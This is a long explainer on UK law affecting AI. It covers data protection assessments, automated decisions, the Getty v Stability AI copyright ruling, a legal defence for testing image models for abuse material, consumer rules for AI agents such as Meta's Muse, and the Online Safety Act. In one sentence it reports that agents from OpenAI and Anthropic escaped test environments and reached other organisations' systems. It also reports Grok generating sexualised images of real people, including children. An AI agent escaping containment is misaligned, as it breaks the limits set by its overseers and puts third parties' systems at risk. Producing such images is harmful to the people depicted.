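The data protection impact assessment is the closest thing in general UK law to a compulsory AI evaluation. A controller must complete one before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The UK GDPR's examples include large-scale use of special category data and systematic, automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them.

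The assessment must describe the planned processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the ICO before going ahead. Otherwise, the assessment needs no outside approval. The controller does not have to publish it. The law does not prescribe any particular test of the model, but a controller would probably need to run some tests to judge the risk of unfair or inaccurate output.

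An impact assessment also covers a different subject from AISI's evaluations. It deals with the people whose data a system uses and the people the system affects, so it would not normally show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

The ICO has enforced the duty against a deployer. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over My AI, a Snapchat chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the chatbot's risks, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a fine. The ICO objected to the assessment itself and did not have to prove that the chatbot had harmed anyone.

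### Automated decisions after the 2025 Act

Until February 2026, a company could leave a decision with legal or similarly significant effects entirely to a machine only if the decision was necessary for a contract, the law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented. The 2025 Act generally permits such decisions, subject to safeguards. Littler, an employment law firm, thinks this change makes automated decisions significantly easier for employers to use in Britain than in the European Union.

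The new rules cover "significant decisions", which again means those with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, a company must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated analysis of someone's characteristics or behaviour. If the decision is solely automated, the company must:

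- give the person information about it
- let the person make representations
- provide human intervention if the person asks for it
- let the person contest the decision

The old restrictions largely survive for special category data. A company may take a solely automated decision based even partly on such data only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. Companies also cannot take solely automated decisions using data processed under the easier route of recognised legitimate interests.

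Most of the protection now comes after the decision, and the affected person has to invoke it. This works for someone who receives a clear refusal with a contact address, but it is much less useful to someone who never learns that a machine made the decision. The duty to give information is therefore the most important of the four duties.

Ministers can make regulations that specify which cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement, and that add safeguards. Both Houses of Parliament must approve these regulations. If ministers decided that a brief check by an employee counted as meaningful involvement, decisions checked that way would fall outside the safeguards.

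The police are subject to similar rules, but they can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as national security or the investigation of crime if a person promptly reconsiders the decision. The test for the intelligence services is weaker, because a decision does not count as automated if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, even if nobody uses that opportunity.

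The government brought the Act into force in stages. It had planned to start the main data protection changes in December 2025, but they did not take effect until 5 February 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026). Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* lists the ICO's expanded enforcement powers among the changes that began that day.

| Provision | In force since |
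|---|---|
| Ministers' powers to make regulations | 19 June 2025 |
| New rules on automated decisions | 5 February 2026 |
| Recognised legitimate interests | 5 February 2026 |
| Expanded ICO enforcement powers | 5 February 2026 |
| Companies' duty to handle data protection complaints | 19 June 2026 |

### An example: screening job applicants

A logistics company in Coventry receives 2,000 applications for 40 jobs. It sends each CV to a general-purpose model, asks for a score out of 100, and automatically emails a rejection to everyone who scores below 60.

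The company is the controller, and the model's developer is its processor as long as the developer does not use the CVs for its own purposes. The company will probably rely on legitimate interests as its lawful basis. It has an obvious interest in filling the jobs and cannot easily read 2,000 CVs by hand, but it must still consider whether applicants would expect a chatbot to score them and whether a simpler filter, such as asking who holds the right driving licence, would be enough.

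It must also complete an impact assessment before it processes any CVs with the tool. A sensible assessment would include tests with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, age or school, because a model's output can change with a person's background. In AISI's careers test, for example, a model recommended diplomacy far more often to a teenager with affluent parents. As processor, the developer must help with the assessment, but only as far as the nature of the service and the information it holds allow. When the ICO audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools in 2024, it found that some tools inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, and it made almost 300 recommendations.

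Rejecting an applicant is very likely to be a significant decision. The UK GDPR's introductory text gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. If a recruiter approves 300 rejections in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each, that is unlikely to count as meaningful involvement, especially if the recruiter sees only the score. Review by a recruiter who reads the CV and has the authority to overrule the model is more likely to count.

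If an applicant explains a two-year gap in employment by mentioning cancer treatment, and the model marks the applicant down for it, the decision rests partly on health data and the stricter rules apply. Explicit consent is a poor solution because applicants may feel unable to refuse. The company could remove such details before the application reaches the model, although the model may still infer an illness from what remains. The company could instead have a recruiter make the decision.

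For the other rejections, the email should say that the decision was automated and explain how to challenge it and reach a person who can change it. A dissatisfied applicant can complain to the company, which must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days, and then to the ICO. The applicant can also claim compensation in court for a breach of data protection law, or bring a discrimination claim under equality law in an employment tribunal. These claims would normally be against the employer, as in the government's 2024 example of a biased recruitment tool.

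### What the ICO can do

The ICO can demand information and documents, inspect a company's systems, and order it to change or stop what it is doing with personal data. The 2025 Act also lets the ICO compel people to attend interviews. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the main principles, people's rights or the rules on automated decisions. For lesser breaches, such as failing to do an impact assessment, the limit is £8.7 million or 2%. An order to stop using a dataset could cost a frontier developer more than either fine if it had to retrain a model.

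The ICO can now also make a company commission a report from an approved person. The ICO chooses the subject and the company nominates the writer. If the ICO considers that person unsuitable, it can choose someone else, and the company pays either way. This lets the ICO obtain specialist work on an AI system without employing the specialists. The report has to concern compliance with data protection law, so it could examine whether a model reveals personal data but not whether it helps with cyberattacks. A law on AI testing could still adopt the same mechanism.

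The ICO has publicly described its approach to the largest developers as supervision. In August 2026 ITPro reported that the ICO was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had escaped test environments and reached other organisations' systems. The ICO itself said only that it had "regular proactive supervisory engagement" with AI developers, including those two, and was monitoring developments closely, which falls short of a formal investigation. The enforcement it publicised in October and November 2026 was on other subjects, including a £105,000 fine for a solar panel company's nuisance calls and reprimands for two police forces.

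On 24 November 2026 the ICO published *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data protection responsibilities* (2026). In it, William Malcolm, the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk and innovation, wrote that companies developing these agents must build in privacy from the start and be able to show that they continue to comply. An agent that sends out party invitations, for example, may need access to a user's contacts, even though those contacts have not agreed to it. Malcolm said the ICO would act against companies that rushed to market without considering privacy risks or giving users meaningful control. He also acknowledged that applying the law to agents raised new questions, such as how to keep data secure when an agent's permissions keep changing.

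The ICO plans to answer some of these questions in guidance due in spring 2027. It closed a call for evidence in mid-November and is working with other regulators on the same products. Final guidance on the new rules for automated decisions is also pending. The ICO began consulting on it on 31 March 2026, according to TechRound (2026), and SCL still described it as forthcoming in November. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* expected a statutory code on AI and automated decisions in 2026, which would carry more weight than guidance. Companies have had to apply the phrase "meaningful human involvement" since February without final guidance on what it means.

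The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* describes two existing services: a Regulatory Sandbox, which helps companies design data protection into new products, and Innovation Advice, which answers their questions. In July 2026 the ICO also proposed a statutory sandbox that would give companies "time-limited flexibility from parts of data protection law" to test new ideas, ITPro reported. This would require a change in the law. The new sandbox might let a developer test a product that current rules prevent, but it would not give outside testers access to anyone's model.

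### Getty Images v Stability AI

Copyright applies to training because developers copy books, photographs and music to do it. A UK exception from 2014 allows copying for computer analysis without permission, but only for non-commercial research. Copying abroad does not infringe UK copyright, which leaves open whether a company may train a model abroad and then offer it in Britain.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability accepted that some of Getty's images had been used in training, and that the original dataset contained about 12.3 million of them. But Getty abandoned its claim about training by the end of the trial in June 2025, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* attributes the lack of evidence partly to Stability's limited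 records and partly to witnesses who said that all the work ran on servers outside the country. Getty also dropped a claim about the model's output after Stability blocked the relevant prompts.

Getty's remaining argument was about imports. UK law forbids a business from importing, possessing or distributing an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An infringing copy includes an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because Stability had copied Getty's photographs while making it.

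The High Court ruled on the claim in *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, such as a file stored in the cloud, since copyright owners would otherwise lose protection whenever a copy was electronic. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has at some point contained a copy of the work. In an earlier case, a memory chip counted as an infringing copy during the short time that it held a copyright work. Both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what the model produces, did not store Getty's photographs. The judge found that they never had, so she dismissed the claim.

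Getty won on trade marks because some early versions of the model had generated images with imitations of Getty's watermarks. The judge called the trade mark findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope".

Offering a foreign-trained model in Britain is therefore not an infringement merely because the developer copied works to train it. If the ruling were overturned, how the developer supplies the model would matter. The judge considered that making weights available for download, followed by downloads in the UK, amounted to importing them, but that using a model that stays on a foreign server did not, according to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. A British business that downloaded the weights could therefore also be at risk if the ruling were overturned and it had reason to believe that the model was an infringing copy.

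The High Court's finding about storage in Getty may not hold for every model. Some language models can reproduce long passages of their training text, and the court did not have to consider a model of that kind. A week after the judgment, a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they had memorised.

The judgment also did not decide whether training in Britain infringes copyright. In December 2025 the judge had the order record that Getty had pursued its abandoned claims until closing submissions, so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on them. At the same hearing, reported as the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she allowed Getty to appeal on the import question, which she called new, important and open to reasonable disagreement. She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks.

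The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Lewis Silkin does not expect a decision until 2027 (*The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit*, 2026).

### Government policy on copyright and training

In December 2024 the government opened a consultation and said it preferred a new copyright exception, which would let developers train on works they could lawfully access unless the owners opted out. Developers would also have had to be more open about their sources. News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training data* (2026) reports that, of about 10,000 respondents to the online survey, 88% wanted to require licences in all cases and 3% supported the government's option. Most responses reflected the views of the creative industries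 and many used template letters, so the figures do not measure public opinion. Some critics in the technology sector also opposed the plan because they thought an opt-out would leave Britain stricter than competing countries.

In March 2026, ministers dropped their preference for a copyright exception. In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they said they would not change copyright law until they were confident that reform would serve both the economy and creators. They doubted that an exception would bring much investment to Britain. They decided not to intervene in the licensing market, and to watch what courts and other governments did about models trained abroad. They also planned to develop best practice on disclosing training data, which might inform a later law.

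The existing law therefore continues to apply. According to Lewis Silkin, the report concluded that several stages of developing a model are likely to infringe copyright if a company carries them out in the UK without permission. That conclusion and the Getty ruling give developers a reason to train models elsewhere and sell them in the UK.

Creators' groups have focused on disclosure, because they cannot license or defend works without knowing who has used them. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords communications committee, said in May 2026 that voluntary best practice would not "promote licensing, drive compliance or enable robust enforcement". Technology companies preferred general commitments led by industry. In August, in response to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, the government said it was still considering what developers could reasonably disclose and whether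 the law should require it.

Andy Burnham's government has not set out its own policy on AI and copyright. By October, responsibility was unclear enough that the Commons culture committee asked who was in charge. In the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026), the committee's chair, Dame Caroline Dinenage, also asked when ministers would publish their review of creators' control over their work, and when they would begin a consultation, planned for the summer, on digital copies of people's voices and faces.

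On 3 December 2026, News Anyway reported that ministers had still not ruled out an exception for commercial data mining. The article covered a Cambridge University study in which Clementine Collett interviewed 19 representatives of creative industry bodies, who wanted a legal duty to disclose training data. A list of works alone would not have been enough for Getty's training claim to succeed, because Stability already accepted that it had used some of Getty's images, and Getty needed records of where the copying took place.

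## 2025 to 2026: a legal defence for testing whether models produce illegal images

A tester who wanted to know whether an image model would produce child sexual abuse material could find a fault only by creating an illegal image. There was no legal substitute, like the invented people a tester can use to check whether a model leaks home addresses.

The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make or distribute an indecent photograph of a child, and the Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes it an offence to possess one. In 1994 Parliament extended the 1978 Act to "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. A realistic AI-generated indecent image of a child is therefore illegal even if no real child appears in it, as the lawyer Vicky Lankester explains in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The Coroners and Justice Act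 2009 covers some images that do not look like photographs, such as cartoons.

The law has defences for work on preventing or investigating crime, and for the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, but a company testing its own product in good faith could not be sure that any of them applied. The government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) said that developers "can't carry out safety testing" for this reason. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explains the new powers to Parliament, says more cautiously that companies are blocked or face "significant legal risk". A developer could inspect its training data, or check whether a model would produce legal images of naked adults, and infer whether the model could produce illegal images, but it could not test this directly without legal risk.

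### The amendment of November 2025

On 12 November 2025 the government tabled an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, a criminal law bill then in the Lords. The bill already allowed ministers to authorise tests on tools suspected of being made to generate child abuse images. The amendment replaced that power with one that covered any technology and also allowed tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made or shared without consent.

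The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the NSPCC's *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse* (2026). The testing provisions, sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, came into force on 29 June. Section 111 lets a Secretary of State make regulations that give a defence to testers whom a Secretary of State has authorised. Both Houses must approve the regulations under the affirmative procedure, and ministers must then authorise each tester. Ministers appear not to have made any regulations yet, so testers are in the same legal position as before.

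The Act does not specify what kind of organisation may apply. The press release mentioned AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed. The Home Office memorandum says ministers could also authorise civil servants. According to the press release, the technology secretary and the home secretary were expected to choose the testers. The technology department has since closed, but the Act refers only to "the Secretary of State", which in law means any secretary of state, so another department can take over without new legislation.

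The purpose of authorised testing can be to investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or to find out whether a technology could be used that way, whatever its makers intended. A developer of a general-purpose model would want to run the second kind of test.

The Act leaves the safeguards to the regulations, which may:

- attach conditions to an authorisation, or let the minister set them case by case
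- allow the minister to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation
- make it an offence, punishable by a fine, to break a condition
- charge testers fees to cover the government's costs

The government said a group of experts in AI and child safety would help design rules to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal images and look after the researchers who have to see them. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" when he introduced the amendment (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Parliament will be able to check that promise when it votes on the regulations. It will not vote on who becomes a tester or on the conditions set for individual testers, which the Home Office considers essentially contractual or regulatory matters.

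One minister's decision will cover the whole United Kingdom, although much of the criminal law involved is devolved. Ministers must consult the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's justice department before making regulations on devolved matters, but do not need their consent. When a committee of the Scottish Parliament asked why, the UK government replied that separate schemes could lead to different criteria and safeguards, and that waiting for consent could cause delays (Scottish Parliament, *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). The committee pointed out that the two parliaments could keep the rules consistent by coordinating separate laws, but accepted the power in principle.

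### The offences it covers

Section 112 lists the offences to which regulations can provide a defence. For England and Wales they are:

| Conduct | Where the offence is |
|---|---|
| Making, sharing or possessing indecent photographs or pseudo-photographs of children | Protection of Children Act 1978; Criminal Justice Act 1988 |
| Possessing other prohibited images of children | Coroners and Justice Act 2009 |
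| Making, possessing or supplying a tool for generating child abuse images | Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended in 2026 |
| Possessing a manual on abusing children | Serious Crime Act 2015 |
| Possessing extreme pornography; possessing or publishing pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation | Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 |
| Sharing intimate images, or creating or requesting fake ones of adults | Sexual Offences Act 2003 |
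| Publishing obscene material; sending indecent messages over a public network | Obscene Publications Act 1959; Communications Act 2003 |

The manuals offence means the scheme can cover text as well as images, for example when a tester asks a chatbot for advice on grooming. None of the listed offences concerns terrorism or weapons.

The list in section 112 also omits two other pornography offences created by the same Act, one on images of sex between relatives and one on images of sexual activity in which someone is, or pretends to be, under 16. A realistic AI image could fall within either offence. A tester could still argue that they had a legitimate reason for having the image, which is a defence to possession under both. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulations, again with the approval of both Houses.

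### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

The government announced the amendment alongside new IWF data comparing the first ten months of 2024 with the same months of 2025:

| IWF count, January to October | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of AI-generated material acted on | 199 | 426 |
| AI images and videos | 6,459 | 5,560 |
| Items in Category A, the most serious | 2,621 | 3,086 |
| Images of children aged two or under | 5 | 92 |

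The headline figure, that reports had more than doubled, is a count of web pages. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counts a page as one report if its analysts confirm at least one illegal image or video on it, and a page may contain many. The analysts also count and grade each image and video separately, and that total fell by about 14%. The IWF's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) omits this fall, though the notes to the government's press release include it. The rise in the most serious material, from 41% of items to 56%, is clearer.

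The number of videos grew much faster. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385% according to the government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which implies 13 the year before.

These figures cover only the material the IWF found, which depends partly on where its analysts looked and what the public reported, so they are not an estimate of how much exists. As AI images become harder to tell from photographs, analysts may also record more of them as photographs.

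The published counts do not show which models produced the images, which is their main weakness as evidence for a law on testing. In March 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found a guide to making abuse images with one mainstream image model, which suggests that testing such models would be useful. But the IWF's *AI giving offenders ‘DIY child sexual abuse’ tool* (2025) reports that its chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, told MPs in 2025 that analysts had found dozens of models trained on images of real victims. Offenders make these by further training ordinary models that anyone can download. A developer's test would help against them only if it also measured how easily someone could retrain the model for abuse. The developer would have to run the test before releasing the model, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

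### The offence of making an image generator

The Act deals with those specialised models through a separate offence. Child sexual abuse images were already illegal, but the models that offenders had adapted to make them were not. It will be illegal to make or adapt a "thing", which can be a program, a file or an online service, for creating such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and company directors can be personally liable if they agreed to the offence or knowingly let it happen. The offence was still not in force in late August 2026.

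The government's factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the Act contains no exemption for them. A developer that built a model to create abuse images would commit the offence. Ordinary developers do not, because they do not make or adapt their models for that purpose, even if a determined user can get a model to produce such an image.

In *CCo Parliamentary Briefing Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), the Children's Commissioner for England supported widening the offence to cover every image generator capable of producing such material. That would have given developers a strong reason to test their models. It could also have made it a crime to possess many general-purpose image models, including those whose developers had taken reasonable precautions, since few safeguards stop every user.

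Investigators need a defence to this offence too, because keeping a copy of an illegal model for study would break the law. The offence has its own defence for preventing or investigating crime, which a charity might use, but the charity would have to prove it in court after being charged. An authorisation under section 111 would settle beforehand whether the charity had a defence.

### What an authorised tester could not do

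If ministers authorise the London testing firm from the earlier example, the Californian developer can still refuse to give it a model before release. Nothing in the Act overrides terms of use that forbid requests for sexual images, and if the developer closes the firm's account, the firm has no remedy under the scheme. The firm could freely test a model it had downloaded, so for outsiders the defence will be most useful with downloadable models.

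Developers benefit more than outside testers, since they already have access to their own models. But a British defence does not change other countries' laws, so a developer that tests its models in California must also comply with American law.

Sections 111 and 112 also do not require anyone to act on the results. The London firm need not report what it finds, and the developer need not fix the model or delay its release. Ministers could partly address this by setting conditions, such as requiring authorised testers to report serious failures to the government. They could try to set similar conditions for developers that test their own models, but a developer that disliked them could choose not to apply for authorisation.

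A future law could copy the basic arrangement, in which a minister approves named testers, sets conditions and can withdraw approval. Ministers could not easily extend the existing scheme to other dangers by adding offences to the list, because section 111 covers only tests of whether technology can create prohibited material. The scheme would be poorly suited to tests of hacking ability, which raise separate problems under computer misuse law.

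### The argument over compulsory testing

Children's charities welcomed the defence, but the NSPCC wanted developers to have a duty to use it, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, proposed an amendment that would have required providers of online services, including large language models, to assess the risk of people using them to create child abuse images. A provider that identified a risk would have had two working days to report it to Ofcom, or to the National Crime Agency if the Online Safety Act did not cover the service, and then 14 days to agree on measures to reduce it. The maximum penalty under the agency's part of the scheme would have been £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

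In the debate of 2 March 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), Kidron called the government's measure "permission, not obligation". She said that ministers had never told her clearly whether the Online Safety Act covered all large language models, and that Ofcom's power to demand prompt changes was uncertain. She also referred to the scandal over Grok earlier that year, when the chatbot built into the social network X had produced sexualised images of real people. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that at least 23,000 of these images featured children.

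Lord Pannick, a barrister, added that a legal duty to assess the risk would help parents who sued a provider for damages. The prospect of such lawsuits may also weaken a voluntary scheme. A company that tests its model and finds a fault creates evidence that it knew about the danger, so a cautious lawyer might advise it not to test.

Speaking for the government at an earlier stage, Hanson had said the duty would put "unmanageable and unnecessary" burdens on Ofcom and the National Crime Agency, and create legal uncertainty by duplicating the Online Safety Act. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones quoting those remarks and replying that protecting children from this material was those bodies' primary duty. He also said that Ofcom had been ambiguous about how the Act applied to chatbots, which weakens the claim of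 duplication.

The amendment could still have placed a real burden on providers. Almost any capable image model carries some risk of this misuse, and the amendment set no minimum level of risk for reporting, so honest providers might have had to report nearly every such product. Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, asked what standard the assessments would have to meet and what would happen if one was superficial. The amendment specified neither. Because its other duties began only when a provider identified a risk, a provider that looked less carefully would have had fewer duties. It also did not expressly require anyone to test a model. A better version could have set minimum tests and a threshold for reporting. It would also have needed the testing defence to be working first, since Parliament could hardly order companies to run tests that might be criminal.

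The Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Labour peers cast 139 of the votes against. No Conservative voted against it and 11 voted for it, so it could have passed with the Conservative front bench's support.

The argument resumed in the Commons in May, after the bill had become law. A minister repeated the government's position that AI should be regulated at the point of use, and added that the new Act gave the government powers to bring more chatbots under the rules on illegal content. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds responded that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She said that even Steve Bannon was now calling for compulsory vetting.

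## 2025 to 2026: consumer, online safety and sector rules for firms that deploy AI

Unlike the defence for testing image models, some rules for firms that use AI to serve customers come close to requiring tests, because they hold the firm responsible for what the system does. The Leeds mortgage broker cannot know whether its chatbot misleads people or recommends unsuitable loans unless it tests the chatbot before launch and keeps checking it afterwards.

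### Consumer law and the CMA's new powers

Consumer law applies to nearly every business that deals with the public. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 forbids unfair commercial practices, such as misleading customers, leaving out important information or selling aggressively. A practice is usually unfair if it is likely to make the average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken. A business can breach the Act without intending to, for example if its chatbot invents a discount.

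Until April 2025 the CMA had to take a business to court to enforce these rules. It can now decide for itself that a business has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *UK Consumer Protection Round-up 2025*. Cochrane (2026), the CMA's acting head of consumer protection, said in *Consumer protection under the DMCCA* that the authority targets especially harmful conduct and takes particular care over essential spending and moments when people are vulnerable. Mortgage advice could involve both essential spending and a vulnerable customer.

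In March 2026 the CMA explained how the law applies to AI agents. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. That holds even if another company designed or supplied the agent, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Consumer Law* explains. The guidance asks a business to do four things:

- tell customers they are dealing with AI, if knowing this might affect their decisions
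- train the agent to respect customers' rights, and test how it performs
- check its results regularly, with human oversight
- fix it quickly if it goes wrong, especially if it deals with many people or with vulnerable ones

A retailer might test a refund agent with requests about a kettle that broke after three weeks and a coat that the customer ordered online and no longer wants. The customer can normally get a full refund for both, but for different reasons and within different time limits. The guidance does not set a pass mark or call for an outside tester. A retailer that skipped the tests would not break a separate rule, but it would be liable each time the agent wrongly refused a customer a refund.

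### Meta's Muse

On 24 November 2026 Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in Britain. Muse can shop, book travel, chase refunds and send emails. Meta says Muse cannot buy anything or send an email without the user's approval (The Paypers, *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*, 2026).

The CMA had spent several weeks discussing the product with Meta, which changed its terms as a result. In a statement on launch day, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers of agents must explain the risks when people sign up and while they use the product, and must let users easily control what the agent can see and do. Companies must also present their agents in a way that matches how they work in practice. To be sure of that, a supplier would almost certainly need to measure how often its agent makes mistakes.

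Meta's new British terms are more generous than its American ones, according to a Politico comparison reported in El Balad's *بوليتيكو*. The American terms limit Meta's liability to $250, except for gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or fraud. The British terms have no cap, which matters if, for example, a customer's agent books a holiday for the wrong month. Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that the CMA also made Meta promise to use "reasonable skill and care" when providing Muse. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 already requires that standard in consumer contracts for services, so the promise mainly makes an existing right easier to find.

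The CMA has not accused Meta of breaking the law, and says it is still reviewing how Muse works. Meta separately agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO, the data protection regulator. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says the scheme will cover the technology, the user experience and feedback.

No regulator made Meta test Muse before the launch. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said Meta had declined a suggestion to test the agent in the FCA's sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out new products. He added that such tests normally take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the FCA about its plans only the month before, so a proper test would probably have delayed the launch. Reuters had reported that Meta staff were worried about the agent, which in one case sent a message containing random bank account balances. Most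 of the problems apparently came from a bug that has since been fixed.

### The regulators' joint letter on personal agents

Several regulators oversee Muse, and they had begun preparing for such products before it arrived. Four of them published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) on 30 October through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) says the regulators welcomed personal agents but warned of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. They want businesses to consider how to make an agent's commercial interests clear to users, and how users can put mistakes right.

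On 16 November the same regulators wrote to the chancellor, the culture and business secretaries and the AI minister. The DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on their joint work and a statement of what they expect from firms. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that they expect firms to contact regulators early, meet the legal requirements before launch, and assess later product changes against the same requirements.

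An agent can change a great deal after launch. An assistant that helps people understand their household spending might later recommend loans, which could require the FCA's permission. A retailer may let an agent check an order's status but want to run its own tests before the agent can ask for a refund. Legal 500 therefore advises businesses to specify in their contracts who can switch on new functions and how the customer will assess them first. Many suppliers instead reserve a general right to update their service.

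The letter creates no new duties. The forum's members had already addressed responsibility for agents in a March 2026 paper. According to Digital Watch's summary, *The future of agentic AI*, their position is that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. The paper gives the provider of the underlying model a role in monitoring and emergency controls, and leaves day-to-day oversight to the deployer.

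Consumers seem wary too. In one survey cited by the regulators, 66% of respondents trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates particular kinds of internet service, and Parliament did not make chatbots one of them. In an open letter in November 2024, Ofcom explained how chatbots could fit the existing categories:

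| What the chatbot does | Position under the 2023 Act |
|---|---|
| Lets users share its output, or chatbots they have made, with other users | Covered as a "user-to-user" service, like a social network |
| Searches several websites or databases to answer questions | Covered as a search service |
| Generates pornographic images or video | Covered by the duty to keep children out with effective age checks |
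| Only talks to its user, and does none of the above | Not covered |

The last group includes the Leeds broker's chatbot, if it draws only on the broker's own information, and an app that talks privately to a teenager about self-harm. The app's omission is much more serious than the chatbot's.

Since March 2025, user-to-user and search services have had to assess the risk that people will use them to spread illegal content or commit certain crimes, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and give users a way to report content and complain. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have also had to protect them from some legal material, such as content that encourages suicide. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

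A provider must also carry out a new risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. Adding an image generator to a social network would probably count, so the provider would have to assess the generator's risks before launch. Ofcom can enforce this duty. The Act does not prescribe tests of the model, although Ofcom's guidance lists product testing among the evidence that larger or riskier services may need.

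Ofcom relied on these duties when it opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 over Grok's sexualised images of real people. It set out to check whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, prevented people from seeing illegal images and removed them quickly. Grok also had its own app and website, run by X's sister company xAI, where the same model could make the same images. In February Ofcom said it could not investigate this standalone service for creating illegal images because of how the Act treats chatbots.

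The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers new powers to address this gap, but a standalone chatbot comes under the rules on illegal content only when they make regulations that cover it. The powers are also limited to illegal content, and much of what worries parents about chatbots, such as encouraging an eating disorder, may be legal.

The 2026 Act has had a clearer effect on services that host images. According to SCL, Ofcom has responded to the Act by proposing that social networks and search services should have 48 hours after a report to take down intimate images shared without consent. The consultation closes on 20 January 2027. Ofcom is also checking whether services use hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known illegal images, including deepfakes. It is investigating two companies. Hash matching detects copies of images already identified, so it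 does little against a model that produces a new image each time.

### Financial firms and their senior managers

The FCA requires more of the Leeds broker than Ofcom does, because mortgage advice is a regulated activity. Technology companies can fall under the same rules. The week Muse launched, the FCA warned that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it if its product gives financial advice or makes payments, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026). Unlike the American version, the British version of Muse cannot read bank balances or give personalised financial guidance. Meta says it wants to connect Muse to British banks once it has spoken to regulators and obtained any licences it needs.

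The FCA has no special rules for AI and does not plan any. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services*, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi said in December 2025 that the technology changes "every three to six months". The FCA relies on general rules, above all the Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023. Under the duty, a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It has to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA expects the same results when a firm uses an agent, according to Financial Institutions News.

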